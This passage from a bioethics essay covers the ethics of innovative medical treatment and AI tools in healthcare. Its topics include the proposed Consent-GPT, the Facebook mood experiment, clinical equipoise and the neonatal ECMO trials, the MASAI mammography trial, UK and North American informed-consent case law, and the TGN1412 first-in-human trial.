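"Innovative use" here refers to a level of risk, whereas "innovative treatment" refers to the aim of helping a particular patient. The main example is Consent-GPT, a proposed language model that would talk to patients in the weeks before surgery and seek their consent. The evidence for it includes a randomised trial in which language models gave patients information comparable in quality to that from doctors. Patients would have more time to ask questions, and doctors could spend longer with those who needed them. But the model might invent facts, miss signs that a patient was confused or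 under pressure, or steer the patient's decision.

Allen and colleagues judge the risk moderate, which makes Consent-GPT an innovative use. The hospital would need ethics committee approval. At first, staff would evaluate every conversation and the surgeon would review each patient's consent. Later they might check only the conversations that the model, a clinician or the patient flagged as difficult. A trial or cohort study would compare the tool with ordinary consent. Any patient could choose to talk to a human instead.

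The scheme would close a gap in the British rules, under which a hospital could present Consent-GPT as service improvement and avoid ethics review. The scheme's weakness is that the team that wants the tool also classifies it, and the categories leave a lot of room for judgement. The scheme's examples put image analysis in the lowest category, even though a missed tumour can be fatal. Someone outside the team should confirm any "standard" classification, since that classification removes the need for a committee.

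The classification also has to be repeated, because a software update can change a tool's risks. Allen and colleagues accept that risks are hard to estimate, especially for general-purpose systems, and suggest using human clinicians' performance as a benchmark until better measures exist.

### Companies that test products on their own users

Research rules mostly do not apply to a company that tries a novel AI system on its users. The Common Rule (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2018) covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, so it normally does not cover a privately funded company. The FDA's rules apply only to products the agency regulates, such as software for diagnosing disease. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to research regardless of who funds it.

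For a week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether this changed the mood of what they wrote. It did not specifically warn them. Two of the three researchers had links to Cornell University, but its ethics board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the editor of the journal that published the results expressed concern about the lack of consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

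The British framework covers only health and social care research, and it is statutory guidance that NHS bodies and local authorities in England must take into account. A company would therefore not need an ethics committee's approval to test whether a more affectionate chatbot keeps lonely adults talking for longer. It normally would need approval if it ran the same study on NHS patients through a hospital.

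Extending the rules to all companies would not be enough, because the definitions would still exclude much product testing. A developer that compares two versions of a chatbot usually wants to improve its own product, not to produce general knowledge, much as a hospital might want to improve its own service. The Belmont commission saw that "social experimentation" might raise different problems from medical research and left the issue to a later body. A rule based on risk would cover the chatbot test whether or not the company planned to publish the results.

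## Judging whether the uncertainty justifies exposing people

An ethics committee reviewing a trial has to decide whether the trial is fair to its participants. In the usual design, researchers assign half the patients at random to a new treatment and the other half to the established one. If one treatment is better, half the patients get the worse one. A doctor who knew which was better would have to offer it to everyone, so random assignment is hard to defend unless there is real uncertainty about which is better. Ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise, and they disagree about who has to be uncertain.

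### From the single doctor to the profession

Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, introduced the term "equipoise" in *Medical Experimentation* (1974). In his view, a doctor owes each patient personal loyalty, and may let chance choose between two treatments only when undecided about which is better. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), Freedman argued that hardly any trial could meet this requirement as people then understood it, because it seemed to require that all the evidence, including a doctor's hunches, be exactly balanced.

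Researchers usually plan a trial because something already favours the new treatment. Even if the evidence is balanced at the start, the first results will upset that balance. Each pair of patients contributes equally to the final statistics, so a doctor who feels unable to enrol the last pair should have felt the same after the first. Such preferences also caused practical problems, as when a trial of breast cancer treatments collapsed for lack of patients, largely because its own investigators preferred one of the treatments.

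Freedman rejected several remedies. One was to hide the results from the doctors until the trial ended, which he compared to not calling the laboratory for a patient's test results. Another was to ask patients to accept slightly worse care for the sake of science, but he doubted that enough would agree, especially among the very ill.

Freedman proposed instead that the profession's uncertainty should count. Clinical equipoise exists when expert clinicians disagree about which treatment is better, or soon would if the treatment is new. A doctor may then strongly prefer one treatment and still enrol patients, as long as they recognise that responsible colleagues prefer the other. Freedman's reason was that doctors earn their licences after learning what the profession has validated, "not after they reveal a superior capacity for guessing", so a doctor has no duty to act on a hunch that colleagues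 do not share. The argument resembles the Bolam test, and Freedman noted that ignoring such a hunch could not support a malpractice claim. He thought a doctor with a strong preference might have to disclose it, and the patient could then decline to join.

Freedman required that clinical equipoise exist at the start of a trial and that the trial, if successful, be likely to end it. The first condition rules out trials of quack remedies that no expert supports, and the second rules out trials so artificial that no doctor would change practice because of them.

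The definition doesn't make clear whether experts must actually disagree or whether the evidence must give them good reason to. Experts can disagree out of stubbornness or agree on a treatment that nobody has tested properly. Freedman thought equipoise ended when no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the old treatment, which suggests that the evidence matters more than how many experts take each side. This reading is also more useful to a committee, which can examine the evidence itself.

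### The newborn ECMO trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a simplified heart-lung machine. It draws blood from the body, adds oxygen and pumps the blood back, so damaged lungs can rest. Doctors began using it in the 1970s for newborns whose lungs were failing. It is invasive and requires an anti-clotting drug, which increases the risk of bleeding in the brain. The table covers three of the four randomised trials that compared it with conventional care on a ventilator.

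| Trial | How babies were allocated | Deaths with conventional care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | At random, with odds that shifted towards the more successful treatment | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 before leaving hospital |
| Harvard, 1989, first phase | At random in equal numbers, until four babies died in either group | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Harvard, 1989, second phase | All to ECMO | None treated | 1 of 20 |
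| United Kingdom, 1996 | At random in equal numbers | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

Before the randomised trial reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues had given ECMO to 55 dying babies, of whom 31 survived. They felt obliged to run the trial but did not want to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the babies. They therefore assigned treatments as if drawing balls from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. They returned the ball after each draw, and added an ECMO ball if a baby survived on ECMO or died on the ventilator. They would have added a ventilator ball if a baby had died on ECMO or survived on the ventilator.

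The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional care and died. These results made the odds three to one that the third would be assigned to ECMO. Every later baby got ECMO. Three of the eleven babies treated with ECMO died after going home, two of them from conditions they were born with.

This design always risked producing almost no comparison. If ECMO saved every baby and the ventilator saved none, the chance that all ten babies in the planned trial would get ECMO was 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1 in 11. The chance that exactly one would get the ventilator was about 27 per cent. So there was more than a one in three chance that at most one baby would get the ventilator. Bartlett and colleagues admitted that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. The trial was good for the babies in it, but it did not meet Freedman's second condition because it was unlikely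 to persuade anyone who doubted ECMO.

Ware (1989) explains in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* why he and his medical colleagues at Harvard were not persuaded by the Michigan trial. The one baby in that trial who had conventional care was the sickest, and another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies survived with a modified form of ventilation. But the Harvard doctors knew that 11 of 13 similar babies at their two hospitals had died in 1982 and 1983, so they planned to stop randomising after the fourth death in either group. Pearl O'Rourke and her colleagues published the medical results in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (1989).

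When the fourth baby died, the difference between the groups was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Some of Ware's colleagues thought randomisation should have continued. Ware disagreed, using a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a degree of belief and revises it as results arrive. He started with a one-third probability each that ECMO was worse, the same or better. After 19 babies, those probabilities became 1, 10 and 89 per cent. When the starting belief was instead based on the hospitals' earlier deaths, the probability that ECMO was better rose above 99 per cent.

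In a comment published with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the Harvard trial should never have assigned any baby to conventional care, because the earlier evidence was already strong enough. So competent people who had seen much the same data disagreed about whether the uncertainty ended before the Harvard trial, at its fourth death, or even later.

British doctors remained unconvinced for longer. ECMO spread quickly in the United States, but *Our study 20 years on* (Macrae and Field, 2016), by two doctors from the British trial, says the poor quality of the two early American trials slowed its adoption elsewhere. Doctors also wanted to know about its cost and the children's long-term health. The British trial enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995 (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal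 membrane oxygenation*). It stopped recruiting early on the advice of an independent data monitoring committee. ECMO saved about one extra baby for every three or four assigned to it. If babies in the conventional group had died at the same rate as those in the ECMO group, about 24 more would have lived.

Those 24 deaths are a strong argument for Berry's view. But the sceptics were also right on an important point, because enthusiasts had probably exaggerated how badly the established treatment performed, which made ECMO look better than it was. The case for ECMO relied on the belief that at least 80 per cent of these babies would die without it. In the Harvard trial, which was tiny, only 40 per cent did. The British figure was 59 per cent, for a somewhat different mix of illnesses.

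The British trial also produced knowledge that the American ones could not. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, Mugford, Elbourne and Field's review of all the trials up to 2007, reports that the benefit lasted until the children were seven. By then, nearly half of the children in the British trial had died or were severely disabled.

Clinical equipoise does not settle whether the British trial should have taken place, because Freedman did not say how large the expert community is. In 1993 many American specialists had made up their minds and many British ones had not. A committee could reasonably count the British doubts, because they partly concerned cost and disability, which the earlier trials had barely measured. It would have had less reason to count them if British doctors had not read the American results.

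### How often new treatments turn out to be better

Enthusiasts for new treatments are often wrong, although those who backed ECMO were right. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined 743 publicly funded trials covering 297,744 patients, including unpublished trials because researchers are more likely to publish successes. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. On average, a new treatment lowered the death rate by about 5 per cent in relative terms, so a rate of 20 per cent would fall to about 19.

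Researchers nearly always hope the new treatment will win, so their hope is a poor guide to which treatments do. That supports Freedman's low opinion of hunches. Djulbegovic and colleagues go further and take the even split as a sign that the trials met the ethical requirement of uncertainty. The split is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If experts could confidently predict success in half the trials and failure in the other half, none of the trials would be uncertain, but the split would be the same.

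Commercial trials have tended to look more favourable to new treatments. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Treatment Success in Cancer*, compared cancer trials run by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline with those of a publicly funded Canadian group. Investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80 per cent of the company's trials and 44 per cent of the public ones. Much of this gap may have arisen because about three quarters of the company's comparisons were of anti-nausea drugs and few had survival as the main outcome. Where the researchers could compare effects on survival, the two groups did equally well, and the overall gap had closed by the last decade they studied.

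Someone considering an untested treatment should expect worse odds than these. The treatments in large randomised trials had usually passed earlier tests, which eliminate many failures. The figures also come from less than 1 per cent of all randomised trials. Spectacular successes do happen, but too rarely for novelty alone to be a reason for confidence. *Estimation of an Upper Limit on the Maximum Effect*, by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, reports one cancer treatment that multiplied the odds of a good result by about 45, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 2 to 1,008.

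### Does equipoise confuse research with care?

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody made the best-known objection to clinical equipoise in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2003. They argued that it applies the ethics of medical care to research, which has a different purpose and different methods, such as random assignment, fixed doses, placebos and extra tests. Treating a trial as care also encourages the therapeutic misconception, participants' belief that everything in the trial is for their own benefit. Miller and Brody would ask whether a trial exploits people. Researchers can avoid this if the study is valuable and well designed, the risks are reasonable and the participants consent.

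The two approaches differ on placebos. Suppose a company wants to compare a new hay fever drug with a placebo, although effective drugs exist. Under the clinical equipoise standard, the trial is wrong because no expert thinks a placebo works as well as those drugs. Miller and Brody could allow it, because a few weeks of sneezing does no lasting harm and an adult can consent to it.

Part of their objection already had an answer. According to Weijer (1997), in *Duty and healing*, Freedman's later work clarified how to analyse the risks of research. Freedman and Charles Weijer separated the parts of a trial that might treat the patient from those that serve only the research, such as an extra blood test. Equipoise applies to the treatments. For the rest, researchers must minimise the risks and show that the knowledge gained justifies them. Researchers can therefore include procedures that do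 nothing for the patient without presenting them as care.

Evans and the philosopher Alex London answered critics partly by clarifying what equipoise means. In other work, London has argued more fundamentally that equipoise need not depend on a doctor's duty to a patient. He derives it from equal concern for everyone in a community, including research participants, so it also applies to scientists who are nobody's doctor. People have a basic interest in avoiding death and serious disability, and no study should knowingly give some of them worse protection than they could otherwise have. When well-informed experts disagree about which of two treatments is better, random assignment gives nobody care that those experts agree is inferior.

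London's argument answers the objection that equipoise confuses the roles of doctor and researcher, because it doesn't rely on the doctor's role. It also narrows his practical disagreement with Miller and Brody. He accepts small risks for the sake of knowledge if they are comparable to the risks of other socially useful activities, so he might allow the hay fever trial. Miller and Brody would usually object to withholding an effective treatment for a serious illness, because the risk would be unreasonable. Equipoise is therefore most useful when the stakes are high, and it is too strict a rule when people risk only mild, temporary discomfort.

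### When there is nothing to compare

Healthy volunteers in a phase 1 trial have no disease for the new drug to treat, so not taking it is plainly better for their own health. Committees therefore cannot use equipoise to justify exposing them and need a different test.

In 2007, David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net risks test, a way for research ethics committees to judge a study's risks. The committee considers each procedure separately. It compares the procedure's risks with its possible benefits to the participant, and then compares that balance with the available alternatives. Any shortfall is a net risk. For example, a biopsy adds no net risk if the patient needs it anyway, but all of its risk is net risk if it is done purely for research. The committee then asks whether researchers have made the net risks as small as they can, whether the total is acceptable, and whether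 it is justified by the study's social value, meaning the knowledge that could improve other people's health. A study too small or too badly designed to answer its question has hardly any social value, so it cannot justify even a modest risk.

Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit to offset the risks of a trial, and many ethicists think that valuable knowledge and consent do not justify unlimited danger. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 forbade experiments that researchers had reason to expect would kill or disable someone, except perhaps when they experimented on themselves. American regulations set no numerical limit on risk. The bioethicist David Resnik suggested in 2012 that healthy volunteers should face no more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. Even with that limit, a trial with 50 volunteers could have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of seriously harming at least one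 of them. The limit is also hard to apply to a new drug, because before the first dose researchers have to estimate the risk from data on animals and similar drugs.

### MASAI: testing an opaque system against doctors

Swedish researchers have shown that an AI system can be tested in this kind of comparison without anyone fully explaining how it works. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. Such software learns from examples, and nobody can fully trace how it arrives at a particular score. The trial instead measured what happened to the women.

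*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Earlier reports had shown that AI increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

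The trial tested whether screening with AI led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers than ordinary screening, a margin of about one extra case for every 2,800 women. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so AI passed narrowly, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. Accepting a small possible loss was reasonable because breast radiologists are in short supply. The software worked with at least one radiologist, so the results are not evidence for letting it read mammograms alone.

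### What is the established treatment for a general-purpose system?

The MASAI trial could compare AI-supported mammogram reading with how Swedish hospitals already read mammograms. A general-purpose chatbot has no single standard practice to compare it with. One person asks it about chest pain instead of calling a doctor, another asks it instead of searching the web, and a third would otherwise have done nothing. Whether experts are uncertain that the chatbot is better depends on which of these alternatives it replaces.

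Average accuracy can hide differences between groups of users, as it can with a diagnostic tool that fails a minority of patients. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of medical questions correctly, doctors 95 per cent and web searches 70 per cent. If 70 per cent of the chatbot's users would otherwise have asked a doctor and the rest would have searched the web, average accuracy rises from 87.5 to 90 per cent, but the majority who would have asked a doctor get less reliable answers. A developer should identify the main uses, find out what people in each group would otherwise do, and judge the uncertainty separately for each. For uses that replace nothing, or that endanger people who never chose the system, the net risks test is a better guide than equipoise.

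Treating the previous version of the system as the established treatment works for one update but not for a long series. If each version may be up to 20 per cent worse than the last, as the MASAI margin would allow, four updates could double the rate of harm (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07) even though each one passed its test. Comparing every version with the same fixed standard, such as two radiologists reading the same mammograms, would reveal the decline.

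## Obtaining consent to something new and uncertain

A competent adult may refuse an untested treatment even when there is a good case for it. (For patients who lack capacity, others apply the best interests test, as in *Simms*.) A competent patient can decide only after learning what the doctor proposes. New treatments are harder to explain than familiar ones because the doctor also has to explain what is still unknown.

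### The duty to disclose risks and alternatives

In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court stopped applying the Bolam test to disclosure because deciding whether to mention a risk is not a matter of medical skill. Two doctors who agree about the size of a risk may still disagree about whether to mention it because one has more respect for the patient's right to decide. Mrs Montgomery's doctor had a policy of not telling diabetic women about shoulder dystocia, since most would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The court said she could recommend a vaginal birth, but only after explaining both options.

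The duty to disclose risks has a few exceptions. Patients may decline to hear about the risks. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and may withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to steer the patient's choice. The court also warned that doctors do not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature.

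In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court settled which alternatives a doctor has to mention. The Court's summary gives the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. The doctor considers four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six. The doctor must then explain the recommended treatment and the other three, with their advantages and risks, and the option of no treatment if that is reasonable, but need not mention the six that were ruled out.

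Under this rule, an innovator must nearly always describe the standard treatment, because responsible doctors will usually regard it as reasonable. A conventional doctor usually doesn't have to mention an untested treatment, because responsible doctors will often think it unreasonable, so patients who want something new may have to find out about it themselves.

### Must the doctor say that a treatment is new?

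In December 2012 Adrian Mills, a fireman, had surgery in Oxford for a brain tumour that doctors had found by chance while investigating his headaches. The surgeon worked through a small opening in the skull using an endoscope, a thin viewing tube. Mr Mills bled catastrophically and had a stroke that left him severely disabled.

*Charlotte Jones succeeds in a claim for failure to discuss alternative surgical technique* (2019), published by Mr Mills's barrister's chambers, Crown Office Chambers, describes the judgment. The judge held that it was not negligent to use the new technique, but that it was negligent not to offer the conventional one, which used a larger opening and a microscope. Mr Mills would have chosen the conventional operation, and the bleed would not have happened. An innovator can therefore satisfy the Bolam test and still lose on consent. But Mr Mills won because nobody had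 offered him the alternative, so the case does not establish that a surgeon must disclose that a technique is new.

Surgeons do not have to discuss every technical choice. Gatehouse Chambers' *Informed Consent* (2021) contrasts two cases. In *Diamond*, a surgeon should have discussed whether to repair a hernia with mesh or stitches, because mesh could seriously affect a future pregnancy. In *Negus*, a heart surgeon did not have to discuss the size of a replacement valve, because he could judge the best size only during the operation. *Informed Consent* questions the decision in *Negus*, since the surgeon knew beforehand that the choice would arise, and the patient might have had a preference.

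The English case most directly about novelty is *Snow v Royal United Hospitals Bath*. Malcolm Snow had rectal cancer. Surgeons had removed such tumours through the abdomen for decades, but in 2015 two surgeons in Bath operated on him from below, using a technique called TaTME. They had practised on two cadavers and operated on one patient before him. Snow's operation took nearly nine hours and damaged the nerves in his pelvis, leaving him impotent and incontinent.

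Mr Snow had signed a consent form on the day of surgery. According to his barrister's summary of *Snow v Royal United Hospitals Bath NHS Trust* (Ellis, 2023), the judge found that the surgeons should have told him that evidence on the new operation's safety was limited, that patients needed to understand this uncertainty, and that this was the surgeon's second attempt at it. They should also have described the alternatives and all the known risks. The hospital argued that published results for the old and new operations were similar, but the judge replied that the comparison held only for surgeons equally experienced in both.

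*Snow* suggests that English doctors should normally disclose novelty, but it is a single judge's decision. The judge also relied on guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which had already reviewed TaTME and told hospitals to take extra care over consent. A surgeon trying something NICE has never examined could argue that *Snow* does not apply, but that argument would be weak, because a reasonable patient is likely to care even more about uncertainty if no outside body has looked at the evidence.

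American courts have disagreed about what doctors must tell patients before a new procedure. *Informed consent for innovative surgery* (Char, Hills and colleagues, 2013) describes a North Carolina patient with a gunshot wound to the knee. Doctors blocked his damaged artery with a steel coil, then a fairly new procedure, and he lost the leg. They had told him that it might not work, but not that they knew little about its risks. One court held that they had a duty to disclose this, but a later court declined to follow that ruling. In Washington State, the court in *Whiteside v Lukson* (1997) ruled against a patient whose surgeon had previously performed her type of gallbladder operation only on pigs.

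Canadian courts have required more disclosure. In *Halushka v University of Saskatchewan* (1965), researchers paid a student $50 to take part in what they called a safe test, without telling him that the anaesthetic was new to them, and his heart stopped during the test. The court held that research participants are entitled to full and frank disclosure of everything a reasonable person would consider before consenting. In *Zimmer v Ringrose* (1981), a doctor used silver nitrate to sterilise a woman, a method the profession had not accepted. The Alberta Court of Appeal regarded this as treatment and did not apply the stricter research standard, but said the doctor should have told her that the method lacked the profession's approval and how it compared with the alternatives.

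Haskell Karp was 47 and dying of heart failure when Denton Cooley gave him the first artificial heart in Houston in April 1969. Karp knew from the consent form that the device had been tested in the laboratory but had never kept a person alive. He lived on it for almost three days, received a donor heart and died the next day. His widow complained that nobody had told him how many animals had been tested or what had happened to them. She lost in *Karp v Cooley* (1974), largely because Texas law measured disclosure by what doctors customarily told patients, and she had no medical expert to say that Cooley had told her husband too little. A court applying *Montgomery* would instead ask whether a reasonable patient in his position would have wanted to know the animal results, as many patients would.

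### What a patient should hear

In *Information standards for innovative surgery*, Hoffmann, Elliott and colleagues developed a standard list of topics for surgeons to discuss with patients. They drew on 44 interviews, 34 recorded consultations, 58 policy documents and 213 published studies, then refined the list with patients, surgeons, lawyers and regulators. The table adapts this list to any untested treatment.

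| Topic | What the patient should hear |
|---|---|
| Novelty | That the treatment is new, which part of it is new, and whether other hospitals already use it |
| Evidence | How many people or animals have had it, how long researchers followed them, and what happened |
| Unknowns | Which questions remain open, that unexpected harm is possible, and that the doctor may change or abandon the plan |
| Experience | How often this doctor has done it, with what results, and who will supervise |
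| Alternatives | The standard treatment and no treatment, and that choosing either will not affect the rest of the patient's care |
| Interests | What the doctor or hospital stands to gain in money or reputation |
| Follow-up | Who approved the treatment, who will watch for harm, and what happens if something goes wrong |

The judge's findings in *Snow* cover the first five topics, and Hoffmann and colleagues add interests and follow-up. They also want the surgeon to have a second conversation after the operation to explain what happened, including any unexpected harm and any change to the plan.

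Doctors need to give figures with care. If none of the first 30 patients has had a stroke, the true risk could still be about 10 per cent, by the rule of three. A patient who hears this figure along with the reassuring news that nobody has had a stroke so far has a much better idea of how little the doctors know.

Patients want most of this information. Char and colleagues asked 383 patients who had recently had surgery, and 85 surgeons, to imagine a liver operation done by various methods. About 80 per cent of the patients said they could not decide without knowing whether it was the surgeon's first time, compared with about 60 per cent of the surgeons. For a new robotic operation, 75 per cent of patients thought it essential to be told that some risks might be unknown.

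Patients cared less about conflicts of interest. Only 24 per cent thought it essential to know whether the surgeon planned to publish an article about their operation. Doctors should still disclose such plans, since patients rely heavily on their doctor's recommendation and need to know what might have influenced it.

### What surgeons actually tell patients

*What Are Patients Told About Innovative Surgical Procedures?* draws on recordings of 37 consultations about seven new procedures in Britain and interviews with clinicians and 30 patients. The clinicians said they wanted to give a balanced account, but few gave one.

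| What the clinician did | Consultations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the benefits | 37 | 100% |
| Gave a personal opinion of the procedure | 18 | 49% |
| Said that some outcomes were unknown or uncertain | 13 | 35% |
| Described risks specific to the new procedure | 12 | 32% |
| Said that it carried no additional risk | 6 | 16% |

In 22 consultations the clinician mentioned that the new operation took longer, but in only seven of them did the clinician explain why that might matter. One surgeon told a patient that he believed the new procedure was better and would want it himself. The patient later recalled that the staff had been especially pleased about the procedure and had called it an improvement.

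These clinicians had volunteered and knew that researchers were recording them, so patients outside the study may hear even less. But the sample is small, and the researchers did not record discussions of established operations, which may be just as one-sided.

Part of the trouble is that surgeons don't always regard a change as an innovation. *Discussing surgical innovation with patients* draws on interviews with 26 surgeons and 16 people responsible for oversight in NHS hospitals. All of them agreed that patients should hear more about innovative procedures, but they found it hard to say which procedures were innovative, and this affected what patients learned. Surgeons also thought patients tended to assume the newest treatment was the best.

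One easy remedy may be for clinicians to stress how few times they have done the procedure. When they did so in the recordings, patients clearly understood that it was new and uncertain. Hospitals could also have someone other than the innovator seek consent, or give patients time to reconsider, as *Endo-Bentall Repair for Inoperable Aortic Disease* suggests.

### The therapeutic misconception

Patients can misunderstand even a full explanation. Paul Appelbaum and colleagues coined the term "therapeutic misconception" in 1982, after noticing that psychiatric patients in studies thought researchers had chosen their treatment for them personally, even when a computer had assigned it at random.

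The mistake is common. In 2004 Appelbaum, Charles Lidz and Thomas Grisso reported on interviews with 225 participants in 44 clinical trials, of whom 62 per cent showed signs of it. About 31 per cent wrongly believed that the trial would adapt treatment to their individual needs, and 51 per cent had unreasonable expectations of benefit. (Some made both mistakes.)

In a 2001 study in *The Lancet*, Steven Joffe and colleagues surveyed 207 cancer patients enrolled in clinical trials. Seventy per cent did not recognise that their treatment was unproven, and 63 per cent did not recognise that taking part might add to their risks, yet 90 per cent were satisfied with the consent process. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a patient has understood, and a hospital that asks patients only whether they felt well informed will miss these misunderstandings.

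The figure of 62 per cent probably overstates real confusion, because hope can look like misunderstanding. A patient who knows that a drug helps one person in twenty, and says "I think it will help me", may be expressing hope. It is more worrying when a patient doesn't know that the treatment is unproven or assigned at random, because that patient has agreed to something other than what will happen.

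Patients who receive innovative treatment outside a trial can similarly mistake it for established care, and they often have no written information sheet from which they could learn otherwise. Doctors can check patients' understanding by asking them to explain in their own words what is new about the treatment and what the alternatives are.

### Can anyone consent to effects nobody can name?

No doctor can disclose a harm that nobody has thought of, so if consent required a list of every possible effect, nobody could agree to be the first patient. One view is that a patient can still give valid consent if the doctor is open about what is not known. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out that no description of a treatment is complete, so valid consent cannot depend on knowing every detail. A patient who hears "nobody has ever taken this, and it may harm you in ways we have not foreseen"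 has an accurate description of the choice. In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court wanted the law to treat patients as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain and accept responsibility for risks to their own lives.

The opposing view is that such consent may be valid but cannot justify the exposure by itself. Unlike Mrs Montgomery, someone facing unknown effects has no figures to weigh and must trust the doctor's judgement that the danger is worth accepting. People who are dying may accept almost any offer. The Nuremberg Code made consent the first of ten conditions for an experiment. The others include earlier animal studies, a risk proportionate to the importance of the problem, and a duty to stop if the experiment becomes too dangerous.

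The doctor may also be to blame for not knowing the risks. Dr Kerr, the anaesthetist in *Hepworth*, could truthfully have told his patient that he had no scientific data on the dangers, but he had passed up more than 1,000 chances to collect some. If a patient's agreement were enough to justify treatment, doctors who avoided looking for harm would have less to disclose and could still go ahead.

The second view is more convincing, and it leaves room for most of the first. If a patient consents, doctors have not used them without permission, but they may still have skipped the obvious tests, started with an unsafe dose or failed to plan for emergencies, and the patient is in no position to check. A patient who accepts the unknown effects of a drug has also not accepted a careless injection, or a doctor's silence when another patient falls ill. As new harms appear, the doctor has to tell patients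 and ask again whether they want to continue. That protects someone taking a daily tablet much better than someone with a permanent implant, who cannot simply stop, so a doctor needs stronger evidence before offering the implant.

### Telling patients that AI is involved in their care

Hospitals can ask for a patient's consent before an AI system reads a scan or drafts a treatment plan. Whether English law requires this probably depends on what the system does. If a radiologist uses software to highlight suspicious areas and then makes the decision, a court might treat the software as a technical choice, like the valve in *Negus*. If the software replaces one of the two radiologists who would normally read the scan, the case looks more like *Mills*, because the patient might reasonably prefer the established method. The law professor Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that doctors would seldom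 be liable under existing US consent law for failing to mention AI.

Some legislators have therefore written specific rules. Since January 2025, California has required health providers who use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information to disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The Act separately requires that people be informed when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This duty covers emergency triage but not most diagnostic software, which the Act classifies differently.

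These rules mostly require notice that AI is involved, which is only the first item on the disclosure list. A patient told that "AI assisted with your diagnosis" still does not know how often the tool is wrong, whether anyone has tested it on similar patients, or whether a doctor could do the job without it. If every letter and scan carries the same notice, patients will probably stop reading it. Hospitals would do better to save the full conversation for systems that are poorly tested or that replace a clinician's judgement, and to mention routine tools briefly.

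### People who never use the system

Consent cannot protect people affected by an AI system they don't use. Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank 100 emergency patients by urgency. One patient can refuse and ask a nurse to assess her instead, but her wait still depends on how the system ranked the other 99. A pedestrian likewise has no chance to refuse an encounter with a driverless car.

A user who accepts a chatbot developer's terms agrees only on their own behalf, so the developer should not treat that agreement as a reason to expose anyone else to risk. Risks to people who cannot be asked need a justification other than individual consent, such as approval by a body that can act for them. Those risks should also be lower than the ones an informed volunteer may accept, because bystanders cannot weigh the benefits and decline, and may not benefit at all.

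## Making the first exposure small: lessons from first-in-human drug trials

In a first-in-human trial, people receive a drug for the first time. The volunteers cannot check whether the first dose is low enough, so researchers have to work that out beforehand. They usually start well below the doses that animals tolerated, as the surgeon in *Simms* planned to do. This precaution failed in London in 2006, when a dose 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed monkeys nearly killed six healthy men.

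### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 as a possible treatment for rheumatoid arthritis and B-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. The antibody binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally multiplies only after receiving signals through both its main receptor and CD28, but TGN1412 could activate it through CD28 alone. TeGenero expected the drug to act mainly on regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. This expectation was surprising because most T cells carry CD28. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to investigate this point may be the root cause of what went wrong.

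Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg of the drug per kg of body weight for four weeks. TeGenero considered monkeys a good model because it believed the relevant part of CD28 was identical in monkeys and people. Some of the animals had moderately raised levels of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, but none became ill.

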